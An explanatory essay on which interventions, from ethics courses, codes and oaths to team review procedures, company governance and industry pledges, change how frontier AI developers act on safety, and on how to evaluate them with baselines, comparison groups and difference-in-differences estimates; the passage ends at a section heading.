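# Which interventions change how AI developers behave on safety: individuals, teams, institutions and the field

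## The four levels and what counts as safety practice

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their safety practice is what they do to find, reduce or disclose the risks of those models, such as testing a model before release or delaying a launch when a test goes badly. What a company says or believes about risk is separate, because its staff can worry sincerely without changing what the company does. Employees, funders, governments and outside researchers have all tried to change developers' safety practice, on the view that the danger is not fixed in advance. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, made this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, including whether they will hold a model back when something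 looks wrong.

Suppose a foundation has a fixed budget and wants AI developers to act more safely. It could pay for ethics courses for engineers, strengthen the team that reviews models before release (if a company agreed to take the help), hire lawyers to draft a change to a company's charter, or fund the writing and enforcement of a new rule at a research conference. Each option could plausibly work, but there are very few experiments to help the foundation choose. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies of "responsible AI" work in companies, a label that covers fairness and privacy as well as safety. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments.

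### Whom a measure acts on

The foundation's options differ most obviously in whom they try to change. An ethics course works at the individual level, acting on a person's knowledge, sense of duty or willingness to speak up. One example would be a course that teaches engineers to recognise when a model could help with a cyberattack. Such courses probably appeal partly because a manager can assign them, a university can teach them, and a funder can often pay for them without any company's permission.

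Team-level measures act on a working group and its procedures. A company might require several reviewers to read the test results before a model ships, or hire more people to try to break the model. The group's manager or the executive above can make these changes. An outside funder can offer money or testers, but someone inside the company has to accept them.

Company-level measures change the rules that bind every team, such as the charter, the board's powers or the company's published policies. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body alongside the board, the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Boards, founders and investors with enough votes can make these changes.

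Field-level interventions act on many companies and researchers at once. A conference chair can require authors to describe how others might misuse their work. Governments can bring rival companies together, as they did at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 developers promised to publish safety policies for their most capable models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had done so. Some of the twelve would presumably have published a policy without the summit, because several developers had been doing so since 2023.

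In 2020 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed governing AI at slightly different levels: team, organisation, industry and government. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) summarises his scheme, which leaves out the individual and makes government a separate level. For explaining what changes a developer's behaviour, law fits better beside company policy, because it puts outside pressure on the company and often works through documents that the company wrote. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies, and a company that breaks its own policy risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows exactly what would count as a violation. Engineers at such a company experience the law mostly through changes in what their employer asks of them.

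### Frameworks, cards, red teams and vetoes

The published policy at issue in Seoul and in California is a safety framework. It states which model capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. Much of a typical framework consists of if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, the company adds security and monitoring before release. Some frameworks also contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if adequate safeguards are not ready.

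A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing how it tested the model and what it found. Shorter versions are called model cards. Developers write their own cards, so a thorough card is direct evidence of disclosure but weaker evidence of good testing.

A red team is a group of people who try to make a system fail or cause harm before others do, for instance by looking for wordings that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Unlike a fixed set of test questions, a red team can adapt to the system it is testing. But if it finds no problems, that is only weak evidence that the system is safe. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that what a red team finds can depend on its membership, instructions, tools and number of attempts.

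A veto is the power to stop a project or a release. Many safety bodies can only advise, but outsiders can easily mistake them for bodies with a veto because both kinds read the same test results and hold similar meetings. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, has no veto. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, can do so without the group, and appoints its members. The board can reverse the decision, which gives it something like a veto. OpenAI is at least explicit about this. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto across the twelve frameworks they studied.

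### Seven behaviours and who controls them

"Acting more safely" is too vague a goal to fund or check, so it helps to break it into behaviours that a company either carries out or doesn't, and to ask who inside the company could change each one. The right-hand column below draws mainly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies; other developers, especially small ones, may divide the work differently.

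| Behaviour | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|
| Testing a model before release | Safety and evaluation teams, with outside testers if the company invites them |
| Giving the testers enough time | The executives who set launch dates and budgets |
| Acting on bad results | The chief executive or a delegate, on advice from safety staff |
| Securing the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model; whoever copies them has the model) | The head of security and the engineers who manage access |
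| Disclosing risks | Safety staff write the first draft; senior executives and lawyers settle what goes out |
| Withholding or delaying a model | The chief executive; in some companies the board can overrule |
| Protecting staff who object | Managers from day to day; lawyers and personnel staff through contracts; the board if the complaint concerns a top executive |

The people who test a model know the most about its dangers, but they control little beyond the first row of the table. They can design a better test, but they usually cannot move the launch date, and when the result is bad they write a recommendation. If the foundation funds training for testers, the tests will improve, but every other row may stay the same.

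Time is the row that outsiders most easily overlook. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days later than its own three-month schedule allowed, and said the delay had made the tests better. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A critic could fairly call that a loosening of the rule, though a tester might call it the first realistic deadline. Either way, the time available affected the quality of the evidence, and a reader of the finished results could easily have missed that.

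Decisions to withhold a model are far more visible, and they tend to come from the top. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models to let its safety and security measures keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The chief executive announced the pause in an essay. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* formally limits the power of its leaders to go ahead with a model. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide, but the board and the trust must also approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks.

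One careless or dishonest employee can undo a company's security, so companies try not to depend on anyone's good character. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, detailed logs and approval by more than one person among the protections for unreleased model weights. Protecting people who object also takes more than goodwill, because the person they object to may be the one who receives the complaint. To address this, Anthropic lets staff take complaints to more than one recipient, including an executive who does not report to the safety officer. Whether such a channel protects anyone depends on what happens to the first few people who use it.

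### How the levels nest

An engineer might notice, two days before a launch, that a model gives usable help with a cyberattack, perhaps because a course taught her what to look for. Her team's procedure determines whether she has someone to report to, and whether a report delays the launch or is only filed. The company wrote that procedure and can change it. It also watches its rivals. If a competitor has already released a similar model with weaker safeguards, a delay costs sales and seems to protect the public less than it otherwise would.

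Companies have written this last consideration into their policies. OpenAI's policy allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, provided that OpenAI announces the change, judges that it adds no meaningful risk, and stays more protective than the rival. Several other developers also measure their risk against that of competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lower standards across the industry. Competitors' behavior can also raise standards, because once one company has adopted a demanding measure, its rivals find it harder to call that measure impractical.

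Practitioners' own accounts fit this picture. Deng and colleagues found that awareness of responsible AI had grown and that companies had adopted more toolkits and guidelines, but practitioners still lacked training and organisational support. In other words, many people now know what they ought to do but work in places that make it hard. Most of this evidence comes from interviews, and people may be quicker to blame their employer than themselves, so it is stronger evidence that workers feel constrained than of how much those constraints affect their behaviour.

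Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to examine a company as a whole, because risk comes from the interaction of software, computing hardware and governance, and because a model can do harm inside a company that never releases it. A conference rule or a release checklist would miss harm from an unreleased model. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) also draws on aviation, nuclear power and finance to argue that better components do not make a system safe if the incentives around them are wrong.

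The widest level is not always the best place to spend money. A new charter or international promise still depends on someone reading a test result and deciding whether to raise a concern. It won't work if nobody on the team can interpret the result or everyone is afraid to speak up.

### Decoupling

Rules at the top can also fail through what sociologists call decoupling, a gap between the formal policy an organisation displays and the work it does. The classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), argues that organisations adopt many offices, policies and programmes because the law, the professions or public opinion expect them. Having the right structure brings legitimacy and money whether or not it helps the work. But general rules often fit particular jobs badly, and close inspection would expose the misfit. So the organisation keeps the structure, leaves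 the work to its professionals, and avoids looking hard at the results.

For example, a school principal might adopt an official reading programme because parents and the district expect one. The principal is seldom in the classroom, the teacher keeps giving the same lessons, and nobody compares what the pupils learned. In an AI company, the equivalent might be a safety review board that has a well-written charter but receives the test results only on the afternoon before launch.

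Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling where outsiders find the product hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect a car, so a car maker's structure stays closer to its work than a school's does. Frontier developers look more like schools by that reasoning, since few outsiders can tell whether a company tested a model well until something goes wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that outside checks on whether companies follow their own frameworks remain limited, with little public information and no standard external audit. Meyer and Rowan also observed that organisations in one industry tend to look alike on paper while their practice varies widely, which is a reason not to take much comfort from a dozen similar safety frameworks.

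None of this requires bad faith. In Meyer and Rowan's account, people inside an organization are often committed, and they solve problems informally in ways no policy describes. A safety team may therefore do less than its company's framework promises, or a good deal more, and an outsider cannot tell which from the framework alone.

A company can also follow its policy to the letter and gain little safety, because the policy asks for the wrong things. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) distinguishes this gap between means and ends from the gap between policy and practice. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, think AI companies are exposed to the means-ends gap. They use the *Challenger* space shuttle, the Three Mile Island reactor and the Boeing 737 MAX to argue that organisations can complete every safety process and still produce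 a catastrophe. These cases show that full compliance can end badly, but not how often, because successes don't get written up as case studies. The two gaps also need different remedies. An auditor who checks compliance with a rule on timely review would catch the board that gets its results too late, but would pass a company whose testers ran every required test and never looked for the danger that mattered.

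## How to tell whether an intervention changed practice

Suppose a foundation pays a company to lengthen its safety testing and wants to know a year later whether the grant worked. The company will probably say it did, but its written policy may have changed without its testing changing, or its testing may have improved for reasons unrelated to the grant. Telling these possibilities apart takes four steps, and the foundation should do most of the work before it spends any money.

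### The procedure

The foundation should begin by naming the behaviour it wants to change, in terms that someone can measure, such as "outside testers get at least 15 working days with a model before release." Almost any evidence would fit a vaguer goal like "the company takes safety more seriously." If evaluators choose the behaviour afterwards, they can look through twenty possible measures and report only the two that happened to rise.

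The next step is to find a record of that behaviour from before the intervention. Contracts with testers may show when their access began, and system cards sometimes describe the testing period. Staff memory is a poor substitute, because people who have just been through a year of reform may remember earlier practice as worse than it was. If no record exists, the foundation can delay the grant for a few launches and record the behaviour during them.

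The foundation then needs a comparison group of companies, teams or launches that faced the same conditions without the intervention. This group provides an estimate of the counterfactual, or what would have happened anyway. Without it, the foundation would credit the grant with the effects of every confounder, meaning anything else that affects the behaviour and coincides with the intervention. Examples include a new law that takes effect in the same month or a scandal at a rival company.

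The last step is to check whether the change lasted once it became hard to keep. A developer can easily spend fifteen days on testing when nobody cares much about the launch date. The check should therefore focus on launches where a rival has just released something, or where early results were bad and more testing would mean more delay. Such a launch may not happen for a year or more, so a foundation that wants an answer in six months will often have to skip this step.

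### The ladder of outcomes

Evaluators can measure an intervention's success at several stages, from a person learning something to a company putting it into practice even when that requires a sacrifice.

| Rung | What it would look like for outside testing | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Staff know that rushed tests miss dangerous capabilities | A quiz after a course |
| Stated intention | A manager says the next model will get 15 days | A survey, an interview or a public pledge |
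| Written policy | The release checklist requires 15 days | The checklist |
| Practice | Testers had 15 days before the last launch | Access logs and the testers' own records |
| Practice kept under cost | Testers had 15 days although a rival launched that week | The same records, for the hard launches only |

Evidence gets scarcer and more expensive to collect with each rung, but a quiz or a checklist can't show that the higher rungs were reached, because each rung requires something that the one below it doesn't supply. An engineer can learn about a danger and assume that dealing with it is somebody else's job. If she means to act, she may have no say over the launch date. Her company can adopt a rule without changing the work, which is called decoupling. A team that has followed the rule through five uneventful launches can still drop it on the sixth.

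These losses add up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that success on any rung leads to success on the next 70% of the time. There are four steps from knowing something to practicing it even when that means giving something up, so only about a quarter of the courses that taught people something would get that far (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24). But an intervention can also skip rungs, so a poor quiz score doesn't prove that it failed. For example, software that blocks a release until the tests finish can change what people do even if they learned nothing and didn't intend to change.

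A developer can do the safety testing it promised without doing it thoroughly, as OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in 2024 suggests. The year before, OpenAI and six other companies had promised the White House that they would red-team their major new models. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* recounts a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. A whistleblower told the *Post* that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. If this one unnamed insider's account is right, OpenAI did test the model, but the launch date determined how thoroughly.

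Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not said how red-team results would affect a decision to release, or whether senior staff had to see the results first. A company could therefore keep its promise to test its models and still launch them regardless of what the testers found.

### Research designs and their blind spots

A randomised trial assigns the intervention by lottery, which guards against confounders, including ones nobody has thought of. But there are very few frontier developers. If six companies took part and three got the intervention, there would be 20 ways to choose those three. Even if they ended up as the three best performers, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20. Researchers can randomise engineers, teams or launches instead, but then people in the two groups may talk to each other. A six-week trial will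 also tend to measure knowledge or intention, because it may not include a difficult launch. Deng and colleagues found that controlled experiments are rare in this field, so anyone who waits for trials may wait a long time.

For whole companies, the best feasible design is usually a before-and-after study with a comparison group. This accounts for fixed differences between the groups and for events that affect both equally, but not for events that affect only one. Companies also choose whether to sign a pledge or accept a grant, and those that agree may be the ones that were already planning to make the required changes.

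Coding documents is a cheaper method, in which researchers check what each company has published against a fixed list of criteria. Other people can repeat the check without any company's cooperation. The method suits changes to safety frameworks well, since researchers can compare the old and new texts. But they can't distinguish a company that does nothing from one that does something without publishing it, and they will tend to give higher ratings to companies that publish a lot.

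Interviews can uncover practice that was never written down, such as who argued against a launch and what happened next. But interviewees may forget, protect their employer or settle scores with it, and some people may decline to take part. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a Future of Life report whose reviewers supplemented public material with a survey of nine companies. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond.

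Researchers can also reconstruct a single decision from emails, minutes and the memories of people who were there. A good candidate would be the pause on general releases of new advanced models that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026, as Eadicicco reported. If the company's written policy caused the pause, staff should have cited the policy in the discussions beforehand, not only in the announcement. No other design shows as directly how an intervention works inside a company. However, the company usually holds the records, and researchers tend to study dramatic decisions, which may be unlike the routine ones around them.

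### A difference-in-differences calculation

The before-and-after comparison is simple enough to do by hand. In an invented example, four companies accept a grant to lengthen outside testing and four similar companies do not. Researchers record the average number of days outside testers had with each model before and after the grant.

| Invented figures | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
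| Companies with the grant | 10 days | 19 days | +9 days |
| Companies without the grant | 12 days | 17 days | +5 days |

Someone who looked only at the companies with the grant would credit it with nine days. Someone who compared the two groups only afterwards would find a gap of two. The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts one group's change from the other's:

(19 − 10) − (17 − 12) = 9 − 5 = 4 days

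This assumes that without the grant, testing time would have risen by the same five days in both groups. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can look at earlier launches. If the companies that took the grant were already lengthening their tests faster than the others, the four days may just be a continuation of that trend.

Imitation causes the opposite error. Suppose three of the comparison group's five days came from copying the companies with the grant. The ordinary rise would then be two days, and the grant would have added seven days for the companies that received it. Field-level interventions are especially prone to this problem because they are meant to spread, and one that reaches everyone leaves no comparison group.

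The average can also hide what happens under pressure. For example, half of all launches might have come within a month of a rival's. Among those launches, testing time might have risen from 8 days to 9 with the grant and from 9 to 10 without it, an effect of zero. Among the rest, it might have risen from 12 to 29 with the grant and from 15 to 24 without it, an effect of eight days. The average effect would still be four days, but the grant would have done nothing when companies were most tempted to cut the tests short.

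### The White House commitments

The most thorough attempt to check a set of AI companies' safety promises covers those made to the White House. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered substantially the same issues, but there were no penalties for breaking them.

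Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. They searched only the companies' own publications for evidence that each company had met each indicator by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6%. The whole team discussed the rest.

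| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal red-teaming; external red-teaming; coverage of all the listed risks | 35% |
| Information sharing | With other companies; with government; membership of a forum; a forum that shares information on risks | 53% |
| Security of model weights | Secure storage; detection of insider threats; access only for staff who need it | 17% or 23% |
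| Reports of flaws by outsiders | Bounties, contests or prizes; AI systems included in existing bug bounties | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | Marking of audio; marking of visual content; tools to identify the company's own content; work on shared standards | 92% |
| Public reporting | Capabilities; limitations; appropriate uses; inappropriate uses; safety evaluations; societal risks; adversarial testing | 64% |
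| Research on societal risks | Empowered trust and safety teams; AI safety research; privacy; protection of children | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Research on problems such as climate change; education and training; helping citizens understand AI | 35% |

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple last with 13%. The average is 54% in the published paper's abstract and 52% in an earlier version. The average for securing model weights also appears as both 17% and 23%, because Wang and colleagues give Palantir full marks in their table of scores but list it in the text among eleven companies that scored zero. Weight security comes last on either figure, but in an index of 16 companies, one disputed entry can move an average by six points.

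The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group scored higher because its business practices fitted the commitments better. They don't think the earlier promise produced more change. They acknowledge that the July group had slightly longer to publish documents, but both groups had more than 15 months.

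Scores differ even more by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Its six members averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. All six members signed in July. The only other July signatory, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average, so an early signature doesn't seem to do much by itself. The forum is also a confounder. Four of the signatories launched it five days after the White House announcement, as Ee and O'Brien point out, and it has since published technical reports meant partly to help companies keep such commitments. Nobody can use these scores to separate the forum's effect from the pledge's.

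The July and September groups also signed slightly different promises. The July commitments that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful than any yet released. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company with a weak model could therefore have committed to more under the September wording than under the July wording.

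Comparing types of commitment requires similar care. The average score for marking AI-generated content was 92%, but many companies received the points automatically because they make no audio or visual models. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%, which is still high. Public reporting is more informative. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models, but only five reported safety evaluations.

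### What the scores leave open

The study does well at the first of the four steps, naming behaviours, and much less well at the others. It has no baseline from before July 2023. The researchers' automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn a point for something it did months before it signed. The study also has no comparison group, because all 16 companies made the promises. It scored each company only once, at the end of 2024, so it can't show whether companies kept a practice through a difficult launch.

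Some of the practices would almost certainly have existed without the pledge. In the week of the July announcement, *There may be less to Meta’s White House A.I. pledge* (Kahn, 2023) reported that the companies were mostly already publishing their systems' capabilities and limitations, and were doing some of the promised security testing. The White House text describes robust red-teaming as "essential for building successful products". A company that red-teams for that reason would get the same point as one that started because of the pledge.

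A zero is just as hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence, so some may keep their promises without saying so. Weight security is probably the clearest example. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on it, but model weights are among the most valuable things an AI company owns, and it is hard to believe that all eleven did nothing to protect them. Some of the zeros may reflect secrecy, and others may belong to companies that largely don't develop models. The researchers accept that complete openness about security would weaken it. But each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so they think the others could disclose more.

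The scores can also be too generous. A year after the first signing, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models, and that Microsoft's excluded jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Both companies later received full marks for encouraging outsiders to report flaws. Perhaps the programmes had improved by the end of 2024, or perhaps the scorers asked for less. The scorers chose to credit useful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta's work with child-safety organisations, for example, earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI also got full marks for red-teaming, but a yes-or-no indicator doesn't record how long the testers had.

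Interviews can partly check the scores. *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven July signatories what they had done about each commitment, and six replied. The magazine found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less evidence of progress on information sharing, and Wang and colleagues say their results largely agree. This makes the scores more believable as a description of 2024, but the baseline is still missing.

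Wang and colleagues call yes-or-no indicators "potentially reductive" and warn that their sources are incomplete, partly because companies take documents down or bury them in their websites. They also recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did about each promise and whether the commitment changed what they did. Companies would be judging that change themselves, and few are likely to report that a pledge to the White House had no effect.

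An outside researcher could learn more by using archived web pages to score the signatories, and similar companies that never signed, on the same 30 indicators as of June 2023. That would allow a difference-in-differences estimate of the pledge's effect on disclosure. To find out its effect on testing, the researcher would need the testers' own records, especially from launches that were behind schedule.

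## Ethics training, codes and oaths

Randomised trials are rare in research on AI companies, but they are much easier to run when the intervention acts on one person at a time. Researchers can recruit a few hundred engineers, show half of them a code of ethics and compare the two groups' decisions. The evidence on codes, courses and oaths therefore includes several proper experiments. Most of them measure only what people know or say they would do. Two that tracked people in their actual jobs took place in Dutch banks.

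### The ACM code experiments

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, updated its code of ethics in 2018 for the first time since 1992. The code asks computing professionals to consider the wider effects of their work and support the public good. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether seeing the code changes what developers decide.

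The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience, and asked them to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told a random half that the company's culture was built on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the rest only that the company had strong ethical standards. All participants then worked through 11 dilemmas, most based on questions programmers had posted online, and for each chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

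The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. In one dilemma, a developer could download data onto a personal hard drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code would have taken the data home, and so would six of the 56 who hadn't.

Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Codes of ethics in IT*, ran a similar randomised trial with 225 IT students and professionals. One group went through a multimedia version of the 2018 code, and both groups answered questions about ethical dilemmas and their own morals. Again, the groups' answers did not differ significantly. The researchers call their intervention passive and suggest that a more active one might do better.

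The code may still have an effect despite these results. The 2018 experiment had only 49 and 56 professionals in its two groups. Chance alone would often produce a gap of 10 percentage points on a single dilemma in groups that small, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size. The comparison group had also just read that its employer cared about ethics, so the experiment tested only what the code adds to such a general statement.

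A bigger limitation is that both experiments measured answers to questions, not conduct at work. The code could do even worse in real life, since giving the right answer on a questionnaire requires no sacrifice. But it could also help in a way that a questionnaire wouldn't measure. An engineer whose manager tells her to skip a test can cite the code as her reason for refusing, which may carry more weight than a personal objection. It is hard to say how often this happens. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) cites a researcher who conducted 57 interviews about codes in business and reported that fewer than half of the codes influenced what people did.

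One of the dilemmas McNamara's team posed resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected official tests and kept pollution within the limits only during those tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards were willing to write such software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Among the professionals, only one of whom mentioned Volkswagen, 42 of 105 were willing, including 21 of the 49 who had just seen the code of ethics. Students who follow such news may simply care more about ethics, so this is only weak evidence that real cases persuade people better than principles do. Acting on it would take little effort, though, because any course can include a few real cases.

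### What courses change

Ethics courses require more of people than codes do and produce better results, at least on tests. One group of researchers pooled 66 studies of ethics teaching in the sciences, covering 106 courses and 10,069 participants. They expressed each gain in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread, so that courses that used different tests can be compared.

| What the test measured | Average gain in standard deviations | Share of untrained people the average trained person would outscore |
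|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.78 | 78% |
| Moral reasoning | 0.39 | 65% |
| Moral judgement | 0.25 | 60% |

The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and a course with no effect would show 50% in that column. The average course taught people a good deal about the rules but improved their thinking about dilemmas much less.

A later review of 30 studies of courses on the responsible conduct of research separated five outcomes: knowledge, attitude, sensitivity (noticing that there is a problem), judgement and behaviour. The average gain in judgement was 0.33 after correcting for studies that may be missing from the literature. Gains in knowledge and behaviour tended to be larger than gains in the other three, but the review's behaviour category included planned behaviour, moral courage and people's confidence in their own abilities. Much of that is better classed as stated intention.

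The same review found that courses worked best when they were practical, with learners figuring out how they would personally handle a concrete problem, including the emotions and pressures involved. These courses did better than purely intellectual discussion of cases, which many teachers consider the best method. Applying guidelines in class improved people's knowledge, but courses without this exercise did better across all outcomes combined. The reviewers suspect that people resist conclusions they haven't reached themselves, or put in less effort once they have the answer. Either explanation would fit the ACM experiments, where people received a finished set of rules and answered as they would have without them.

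The evidence for other advice about course design is weaker. Courses of more than five hours did better overall, but not on measures of knowledge or judgement alone. People learned less from compulsory courses than from voluntary ones, perhaps because volunteers were keener to begin with. The 66-study review found an advantage in mixing online and face-to-face teaching, but the 30-study review found none once it accounted for other course features.

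Underlying studies that lack a control group may also exaggerate gains, especially in knowledge. *What Research Institutions Can Do to Foster Research Integrity* describes the small body of evidence on improving research practice as "often of poor quality, negative or both". Its example comes from Cochrane, an organisation known for strict reviews of medical evidence, which reviewed attempts to prevent research misconduct. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* pooled 25 programmes and found minimal effects on perceptions, behaviour or awareness. *What is Working, What is Not, and What We Need to Know* (2017) was more positive about focused professional workshops, but reported considerable problems with the measures evaluators use.

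The job search may be the first time computing students have to give something up to act on what they learned in an ethics course. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, nearly all from programmes with compulsory ethics teaching. Among six factors in choosing a job, respondents ranked pay first and ethical concerns last. Some had applied to companies that conflicted with their stated concerns. When the survey pointed this out, only 55% of them said they were now less likely to apply.

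Everyone in the survey had roughly the same exposure to ethics teaching, so the survey can't show what the teaching achieved. Ethics might have ranked even lower without the teaching. Many respondents were also worried about finding any job at all, which a course can do little to change.

Google's *Moral Imagination* workshops are more directly relevant to AI developers. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 70 workshops with the company's engineering teams between 2019 and 2025. Over a day or two, engineers play the parts of people their product might affect, such as users, regulators and attackers, and then write specific commitments into their project plans. This is the practical kind of training that did well in the research-conduct review.

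Nobody knows whether it worked, because Lange and colleagues used no formal outcome measures and did not systematically check whether teams kept their commitments. The teams had also volunteered, so they were probably more open to ethics than most. The organisers could have run a better evaluation without much difficulty by randomly assigning the volunteer teams to go this year or next year, then comparing the two groups' project records before the second group went.

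### Oaths and reminders

Unlike a code, which people need only read, an oath requires them to make a promise. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 honesty oaths that a group of 44 researchers had proposed and selected. The 21,506 British and American participants played an online game in which they could make money by evading tax. Some took one of the oaths first and others took none. Ten of the oaths significantly raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the most effective one nearly halved evasion.

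Eleven oaths had no clear effect, and neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which would work best. A company that wants an oath would do better to test several versions than to ask a committee for the best wording.

This experiment measured what people did with money at stake, so it is stronger evidence than a questionnaire. But the participants were tempted right after taking the oath, and no employer was pressing them to cheat. An engineer who swears an oath in her first week may not face a hard decision for years, and when she does, her manager may want her to break it.

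The Netherlands has created something close to that situation. Since 2015, Dutch law has required everyone who works in the financial sector to swear or promise to make the customer's interests central. For *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2021) sent trained auditors to 201 advisers at branches of two large banks. Each auditor posed as a customer who wanted an €8,000 car, was thinking of borrowing the money, and had €12,000 in savings with no plans for it. A widely used Dutch calculator recommended keeping about €3,800 in reserve, so the customer could afford the car without a loan, but the bank would earn more from lending.

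Weitzel and Kirchler randomly divided the advisers into three groups of 67.

| What the auditor did first | Advisers who favoured the loan over savings |
|---|---|
| Went straight to the request for advice | 31 of 67 (46.3%) |
| Asked how the bank protects its clients' interests | 24 of 67 (35.8%) |
| Mentioned the banker's oath and asked what it was for | 20 of 67 (29.9%) |

The 16-point drop after the question about the oath was statistically significant, and the smaller drop after the general question was not. Weitzel and Kirchler conclude that mentioning the oath does more than remind advisers of the customer's interests. That conclusion seems too strong, because the results for the two questions differed by only four advisers. The oath question also changed the advice less than the 16-point drop suggests. The average strength of the recommendations barely moved, and the main change was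 that more advisers stayed neutral (17.9% instead of 4.5%).

The drop may also have occurred because a customer who asks about the oath sounds well informed or likely to complain. Fear of punishment probably played little part, since the body that enforces the oath issued at most 24 rulings a year between 2016 and 2019, for about 87,000 bank employees. But some of the 16-point drop may have come from customers sounding well informed, since Weitzel and Kirchler cite an earlier audit study in which customers who seemed financially sophisticated got better advice.

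The study can't show what effect swearing the oath had, because every adviser in it had sworn to put customers first. But when nobody mentioned the oath, nearly half still favoured the bank's product. Training may not be much more effective. Weitzel and Kirchler report that Harms (2018) used a similar scenario to audit advisers after an ethics programme at a Dutch bank and found no effect on their advice.

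One question from a customer might matter more than a ceremony or a course, most simply because people forget, or think about something else when they are busy. Abdalla and colleagues describe research by Horton and colleagues in which a short ethics module raised first-year students' interest in ethics and their confidence in dealing with it. The scores fell between semesters, and another module raised them again. A customer's question also reminds the adviser of her promise before she has made her choice, when she can see what the promise requires for that customer. The customer will notice how she responds, so ignoring the reminder would make her look dishonest to the customer or to herself. Weitzel and Kirchler acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of remembering from the effect of moral pressure.

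An AI company could copy this by asking the executive who approves a release to write down, before signing, which test results she has read and why they justify going ahead. This might well work better than an annual course, but the banking evidence supports it only by analogy. Each adviser heard the question about the oath once, from a stranger, but an executive who answers the same question before every launch may soon stop thinking about it.

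Experts also tend to overestimate how well such measures work. Before the results were known, 122 Dutch specialists in financial regulation and policy predicted that the question about the oath would cut loan-first advice by 26 points, and that the general question would work nearly as well.

### Awareness without authority

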